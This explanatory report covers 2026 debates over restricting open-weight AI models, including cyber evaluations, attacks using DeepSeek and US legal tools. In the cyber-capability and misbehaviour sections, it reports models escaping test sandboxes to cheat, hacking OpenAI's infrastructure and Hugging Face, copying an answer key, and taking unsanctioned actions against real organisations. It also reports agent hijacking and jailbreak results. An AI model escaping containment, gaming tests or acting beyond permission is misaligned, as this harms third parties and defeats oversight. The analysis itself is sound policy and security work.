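# Government restrictions on open-weight frontier AI models and their effects on access, enforcement and black markets

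## What open-weight models are and what a ban could prohibit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a paid API. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. During 2026 the United States government considered restricting these Chinese models on national security grounds, while the Chinese government reportedly weighed export controls on them.

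The developer of a closed model can shut off access to it after release. In early June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was too complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. No company could carry out such an order for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

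### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A private user's copy on Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes models (a "model hub"), fills 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or about 1.6 terabytes in all.

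Inference means running a trained model to get output. Airbnb does this when its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen model to answer guests, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

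Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, by the figures in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the smaller version is far too big for a consumer graphics card.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers. Distillation is not the same as theft, though people in the 2026 debate often use the words as synonyms. In the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, JP Schnapper-Casteras calls distillation an elastic term and says the wrong lies in how a developer got access to the stronger model, for instance through fraudulent accounts.

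Fine-tuning, quantization and distillation all produce derivative models. A law against "Kimi K3" would have to settle how many of K3's descendants it covers.

### Where the developer loses control

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Until the release, the company could still have delayed it, changed the model or dropped the plan. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and uploaded the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could have refused a customer or withdrawn it. Moonshot had also removed cybersecurity data from the training material to limit misuse. A developer can only take such precautions before the upload,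 and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the skill back in.

A developer loses control of an open-weight model once the first outsider finishes downloading it. The developer can withdraw the upload before then, but for a flagship release that interval is negligible. Afterwards, others can copy the model without the developer's help. Moonshot AI's K3 is also on GitCode, a Chinese hub, and Hugging Face users can duplicate a whole model into their own accounts, as one did with an earlier Kimi model under the label *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*. Those copies would remain if Moonshot deleted its own page.

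Once a model's weights are released, companies other than its developer can host it. Nvidia (2026) began offering K3 on its own platform on 20 August, a little over three weeks after the weights came out. A company that rents a Chinese model from an American host doesn't have to deal with the Chinese developer. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, which keep its data separate. Other companies alter the weights, as Anysphere did. The same technique can remove the safeguards that a developer trained in, with what Özcan and colleagues call minimal cost and effort. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident.

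Once a model's weights are released, the developer's remaining control over them is the licence. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, with two conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. Moonshot can press such terms against a big cloud company, which is easy to find and sue, but they are much less effective against anyone else. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this episode as evidence of how weakly licences can be enforced.

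### Open weights are not open source

Politicians and journalists use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. In software and in science, open source means that the code, data and methods are public, so that others can inspect and rebuild the work. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, has issued a definition for AI that keeps to this standard. Kimi K3 does not meet it. Nobody outside Moonshot could reproduce the model from scratch, because the training datasets and the methods of collecting and labelling them are undisclosed, according to Nvidia's page for the model.

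Licences also differ. Traditional open-source licences cover copyright and redistribution and let users choose the application. But Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model from December 2026, comes with an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

The weights matter most for regulation because a person needs them to run and alter a model. A statute that prohibited "open-source AI" in the strict sense would miss most of the models in dispute.

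### Six acts that a law could forbid

A ban on an open-weight model can prohibit any of six acts, and a law against one does not cover the others unless it names them too.

| Act | Whom the law binds | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The developer, if it is within the country's jurisdiction | Selling the model as a closed service; using weights that are already public |
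| Distributing copies | Model hubs and anyone else who passes on the file | Running a copy one already has; hosting, since customers receive output and never the file |
| Hosting the model for others | Cloud companies and other hosting providers | Downloading the weights and running them on one's own machines |
| Using it in government or regulated work | Agencies, contractors and, in broader versions, operators of critical infrastructure | All other private and commercial use |
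| Using it at all | Everyone in the country who runs the model or sends it queries | Keeping the file without running it |
| Possessing the file | Everyone who holds a copy, including researchers and archives | Using the model through a host, unless the law forbids that as well |

A ban on publishing model weights has to bind only a handful of developers, rather than everyone who might use or possess them. An American ban on publishing would stop Amazon but could do little about Moonshot, which is in Beijing. China can forbid Moonshot to publish, and Chinese export controls on weights would do roughly that. An American restriction on Chinese models therefore has to start with the hubs that distribute the weights, the hosts that run the models, or the users.

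Derivative models complicate every kind of ban. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on local servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, and to a derivative later hosted in Europe. A ban on use would cover the company with local servers, but a ban on hosting would not. The startup's case depends on how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, and a list of prohibited acts doesn't define that threshold. The European case depends on whether the law forbids Americans to use a foreign host.

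### What people meant by "ban" in 2026

Most measures that officials and reporters called bans in 2026 either fall in the row on government and regulated work or forbid nothing. Dawn used "de facto bans" for both the June measures against Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agreement to let the government approve each customer of GPT-5.6. Those models were closed, so the episode has no bearing on whether a government can restrict published weights.

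The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing the news site Axios, lists several options: putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, tightening procurement rules, and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. Liability would make hosting riskier without outlawing it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described the logic: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He added that the risk should stay low enough for the largest cloud companies to keep serving the models, since startups would otherwise turn to less reputable providers.

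Sanctions are the hardest option to classify. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, reports that the Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, and that this would "effectively block American access" to their technology without a licence. On its face, though, the Entity List governs exports to a named company, not downloading a file from that company or running a copy that someone else hosts.

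The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Selective bans would cover fewer models, but it is unclear which of the six acts the government would forbid.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were more specific in their November 2026 report. They proposed prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's headline correctly called this a ban, but a startup with no government contracts could still use Kimi.

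The restrictions already in force are narrower still. Sharma points out that every one Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. A defence bill, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to purge DeepSeek's models from its systems. A Department of Homeland Security order also keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies. As of mid-October, the government had put none of the open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times article that officials were discussing a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Disclosure would discourage use without prohibiting it, and none of these measures would make it an offence to possess the model weights.

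### Who publishes the strongest open models, and how far they trail

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*).

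The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models is usually measured in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap had at least not narrowed. The May figure was still Epoch AI's newest general estimate in late November, when its *Open-weight models* page listed only narrower studies after it, including one with an estimated lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

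These lags are less certain than they look. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, starting at 155.4.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a later calculation using a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of each open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and Ergo was 175. By 3 December, with no stronger open model out, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days and Ergo's was 177. On this measure, a ban on Chinese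 models alone would set American users of open weights back about three months, provided that Amazon or another American company keeps publishing. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of its training data, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and Astra at 80.8. Amazon designed this second test, and its own Ergo came first among the open models with 65.4, so Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro deserves some suspicion. But Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of its closed competitors. IT之家 reports that closed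 models also beat K3.1 Pro on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave models long tasks. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models there and thirteenth overall.

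## The national security case for restriction and the evidence

People who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models give three reasons. The first is that some models, whoever built them, can attack computer networks or might help someone make a biological weapon. The second is that a model trained in China may have hidden flaws, repeat state propaganda and leave American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers. The third is that Chinese developers undercut American ones with cheap models, partly by training them on American models' outputs.

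Each reason would justify a different law. A law based on capability would cover any model above some threshold, including Amazon's Ergo, but would exempt weak Chinese models. A law based on origin would keep even weak Chinese models out of sensitive systems but would not restrict Ergo. A law to protect American investment would punish developers who obtained outputs by fraud, while Chinese models made without fraud would stay legal.

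Politicians tend not to separate these reasons. In the foreword to their November report for the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Garbarino and Moolenaar cite the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the cost of removing Huawei equipment from American networks and the "stolen intelligence" in Chinese models in support of one set of recommendations. But the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

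### Cyber capability

A developer can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Publishing a model that can carry out serious attacks therefore permanently gives that ability to criminals as well as defenders.

On this argument, a restriction could be worthwhile even if it only delayed the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in August, warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state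 of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The best public estimate of the delay comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

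AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks to attack. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

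V4-Pro did worse on the network than the headline range suggests. It finished behind Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

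The estimate also predates any open-weight counterpart to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Kimi K3 did not. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's own testing body, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

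| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model gained full control of the target program (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the figures show raw ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

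GLM-5.3 came closer. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

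Other results are less alarming. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment. On Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Together, the tests suggest that a published model had caught up with much of the April jump in about five months, at least in building single exploits, but remained clearly behind on long attacks.

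That trend may not continue. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba and Tencent, like Moonshot, had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen flagship without weights. They linked these moves to a Chinese government proposal to control exports of such technology.

### Attacks with DeepSeek and the idea of marginal risk

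Hackers already use open-weight models against real targets. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got in and installed a backdoor at nine of them, so the figure of 200 mostly counts attempts.

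The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model run hacking tools and divide an attack among several agents. It ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

The usual way to judge how much of this harm to attribute to DeepSeek is to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. That estimate depends on what the attackers would have done without the model.

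VAPOR PANDA could have carried out its attacks by hand. The techniques were familiar, and in one attack on a Greek government body the operator used authentication keys that had leaked in 2022 and had probably never been replaced. DeepSeek mainly added scale. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, say the agents pursued several routes into a network in parallel and probably let one operator reach more targets than manual work would allow. The group's list of targets also grew once it began using AI.

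They could also have used a closed American model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that another group, Slime22, had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. But TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to bypass.

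Closed models also cost more. One of Vapor Panda's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads). In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6. At those rates, the intrusion would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek or $1,200 with Opus. A state-backed group can afford either for one target, but the difference matters more across 200 targets.

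DeepSeek probably increased the scale of the group's operation considerably but added little new skill. It is less clear that the open weights mattered, since the group could have paid for a hosted version. An American ban would have removed almost none of the risk, because it would not reach a Chinese group using a Chinese model. The same is probably true of the attacks on South Korean banks that Garbarino and Moolenaar call an early warning. CrowdStrike attributes those attacks to an individual who is probably based in China, according to iTnews.

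A ban limited to the most capable models could also leave out the ones that attackers prefer. TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3, which its researchers think is too expensive for hackers to run. They said DeepSeek's models are weaker but cheap, adaptable and poorly guarded.

### Biology

There is less evidence that models help people make biological weapons. The most direct test is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. Chance could easily explain the difference.

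The trial can't show that the models of late 2026 are equally unhelpful, because they are much more capable than the ones it tested. It also gives no information about trained biologists. So few people finished in either group that the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit.

CAISI (2026) tested a newer open model, GLM-5.2, but only on whether it refuses. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American reference models. This doesn't establish that the answers would have helped anyone in a laboratory. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the biological ability of models would "soon" reach a point where they could do harm. If he is right, the case for restriction will get stronger, but for now it rests on forecasts.

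### The Hugging Face breach

One striking AI-driven attack in July 2026 came from a closed developer, OpenAI. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the company was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with their safeguards switched off. To cheat on the test, the models hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure to escape the test environment and then broke into Hugging Face.

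Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models. This required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards blocked the work because the developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept its sensitive data in-house. GLM-5.2 worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that Hugging Face said would usually take days.

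Schnapper-Casteras points out in the Atlantic Council article that a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented this attack and could have deprived the victim of the tool it used to respond. He argues that the risks don't correspond to whether a model is open or closed, or American or Chinese.

The breach is weaker evidence for Chinese models in particular. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run itself, and a good American open-weight model might have worked. A closed model with an exception for verified defenders might also have worked. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, but a company under attack may not have time to register.

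The breach also supports the capability argument in one respect, because OpenAI's models attacked with their safeguards off, and anyone with the weights can run an open model the same way. Uren opposes an outright ban but expects open-weight models to be capable of this sort of hacking soon.

### Chinese origin

The case against Chinese models as such applies regardless of their capabilities. A company that builds a model into its products also takes on the developer's training choices, which the company may not be able to detect. Garbarino and Moolenaar argue that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

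Lutnick was presenting CAISI's 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models. These tests remain the most detailed public evidence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares the models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The results are relevant to several concerns.

The finding most relevant to ordinary users concerns agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In one test, DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American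 models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Officials cite this figure alongside the hijacking result, but it is evidence for the capability argument because it concerns what a malicious user can get from the model, not harm to the business that installs it.

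These results are evidence of poor security, which can occur without the developer intending harm. They are also more than a year old. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, it found the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A rule based on security tests could admit a Chinese model or exclude an American one, depending on the results.

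The evidence on censorship is more specific to China. NIST says the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The rates are low in English. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines, so moving the model to an American host would not by itself remove the bias. The bias hardly matters for a coding assistant, but it could be a good reason to choose another model for a service that summarises news or teaches history.

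CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the closest thing to a hidden behaviour. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when prompts mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive. A customer's ordinary tests would probably miss this, since few people mention politics when they ask for code, but few customers would trigger it for the same reason. The result does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, and political training could have caused it by accident.

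Other cases of misbehaviour are harder to link to a model's country of origin. In a test by the firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 got onto the open internet through a misconfigured sandbox and copied the answer key, according to The Next Web (2026). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to. But American models have done worse. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

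Garbarino and Moolenaar raise dependence as a separate concern, drawing on the history of Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Garbarino and Moolenaar expect Chinese models to be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them until their origin is hard to trace. They also point to new licence terms for large commercial users, such as Moonshot's.

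The comparison is imperfect because if Beijing stopped all exports tomorrow, American companies would keep the copies they hold and lose only future versions. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights. A ban on use would take away the current versions too, immediately causing a greater loss than the one it was meant to guard against. The better argument for acting early is that switching gets more expensive each year. This argument is strongest for power grids, hospitals and government systems, where replacement is slow and failure is dangerous.

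### Protecting American investment

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Garbarino and Moolenaar say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest model outputs.

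American developers spend billions on frontier models and need revenue to pay for the next ones. If a rival can copy much of their work and give it away, they may earn too little to keep their lead. The military and defenders who use their models would then lose that lead too, which is a security problem if American safety depends on staying ahead. Garbarino and Moolenaar add that the competition is unfair even without copying, because state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses.

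It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to K3's performance. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, wrote that he did not think it could explain that performance. His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. According to Uren, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

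Even if distillation explained most of K3's performance, a ban on using the model would restrict American customers who had defrauded nobody. Schnapper-Casteras wants prosecutors to pursue the fraud itself. Low prices alone are a commercial problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, not a national security threat. In a 22 July letter, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies said that denying startups these models would "entrench incumbents".

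Some of those incumbents have reportedly asked for restrictions. An unnamed source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby it to ban open-weight models. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. These are press accounts of private conversations, and the public record is more mixed. OpenAI signed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models, though Brockman later warned about their cyber capabilities.

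Anthropic's published analysis focuses on GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, which its researchers, Fasano and colleagues, say they could bypass 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, which is a reason to discount somewhat the researchers' comparison of its safeguards with Claude's. Companies on the other side have interests too, such as Microsoft and Google, which sell access to open models through their cloud services.

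## The legal tools available to the United States government

By early December 2026, the US government had restricted Chinese open-weight models only in its own systems and contracts. Private companies and individuals could still download and run them. Some federal powers might also apply to private users, but most cover exports, payments or government purchases, and a free download usually involves none of these.

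### From monitoring to restriction

In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the models and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule containing its first export controls on model weights. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

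The Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese models, The Decoder reports, citing Axios. Advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the drafts. Supporters of restriction regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and some White House staff changed. The administration still seems divided. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested in the autumn that American developers' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for government intervention, according to the newsletter writer Zhou.

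The main options differ in how far they have got and whom they would bind:

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek exclusion orders | In force | Federal agencies and their contractors | Agencies must remove it; contractors can't use it on covered contracts |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposed | The Pentagon, and its suppliers through contracts | The Pentagon couldn't use it |
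| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | Federal agencies, and indirectly their software suppliers | Agencies would have to remove it |
| Entity List | In force against Z.ai; approved for DeepSeek but not carried out | Anyone who exports to the listed company | None |
| Export directive for a particular model | Issued to Anthropic in June 2026 | The developer | None, since the developer can't recall it |
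| Treasury sanctions | The power is law; officials have only discussed using it on AI developers | Americans who deal with the sanctioned company | Uncertain |
| Commerce supply-chain rules | The power is law; rules on Chinese models are only reported | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A rule could forbid its use |
| Senator Hawley's import ban | Proposed | Anyone who imports Chinese AI | Probably none, but new downloads could be illegal |

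### The DeepSeek orders

The broadest restriction in force is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order against DeepSeek. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove any they already have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice. The order was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a supplier whose technology poses a security risk. A council of federal agencies reviews the evidence and recommends an order, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue for civilian agencies.

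Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order took effect on 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June, although the signed order gives July as its release date.

The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A vendor's software can therefore fall under it without carrying DeepSeek's name, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out. The phrase probably covers a chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

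Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that the order also applies to contractors, through standard clauses in civilian contracts. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it, or any subcontractor, has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while performing the contract. It must report any it finds within three business days.

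Suppose a subcontractor on an Agriculture Department project wrote code with an assistant that runs on DeepSeek. The main contractor would have to report this within three business days of finding out, even if no data had leaked. Under the standard clause, a reasonable inquiry doesn't require an audit, so if the assistant's maker never disclosed the underlying model, the contractor could comply fully without discovering that it was DeepSeek.

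The penalties come mostly from contract law. An agency can terminate the contract or bar the company from future ones, and a company that knowingly makes a false claim to the government can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The order does not ban use by private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes, so a contractor can keep its DeepSeek weights and use them for private customers.

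An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception 60 days in advance, but it needs a compelling justification, such as a critical function it couldn't otherwise perform. Until agencies finish removing the products, Mullin encourages them to monitor network traffic and look for signs that data is leaking.

Much of Mullin's reasoning concerns DeepSeek's own app and servers. CyberScoop reports that he cites the risks that DeepSeek stores data in China, that it collects users' personal information and that officials will type sensitive information into prompts. None of these risks would arise if an agency ran downloaded weights on an isolated machine. The order also states that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, but IBTimes UK reports that it supports this by citing research on DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents are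 easy to hijack would be a better reason to exclude the weights as well.

Two parallel orders, from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, cover national security and intelligence systems. They define the excluded products more narrowly than the civilian order and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Before any of these orders, the Navy and the Commerce Department had kept DeepSeek off their devices, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had restricted its use by government staff.

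The 2018 act could quickly support a wider ban on government use. If the council recommended an order against Moonshot or Alibaba, DHS could issue one without waiting for Congress.

### Bills on government use and the definition of a derivative

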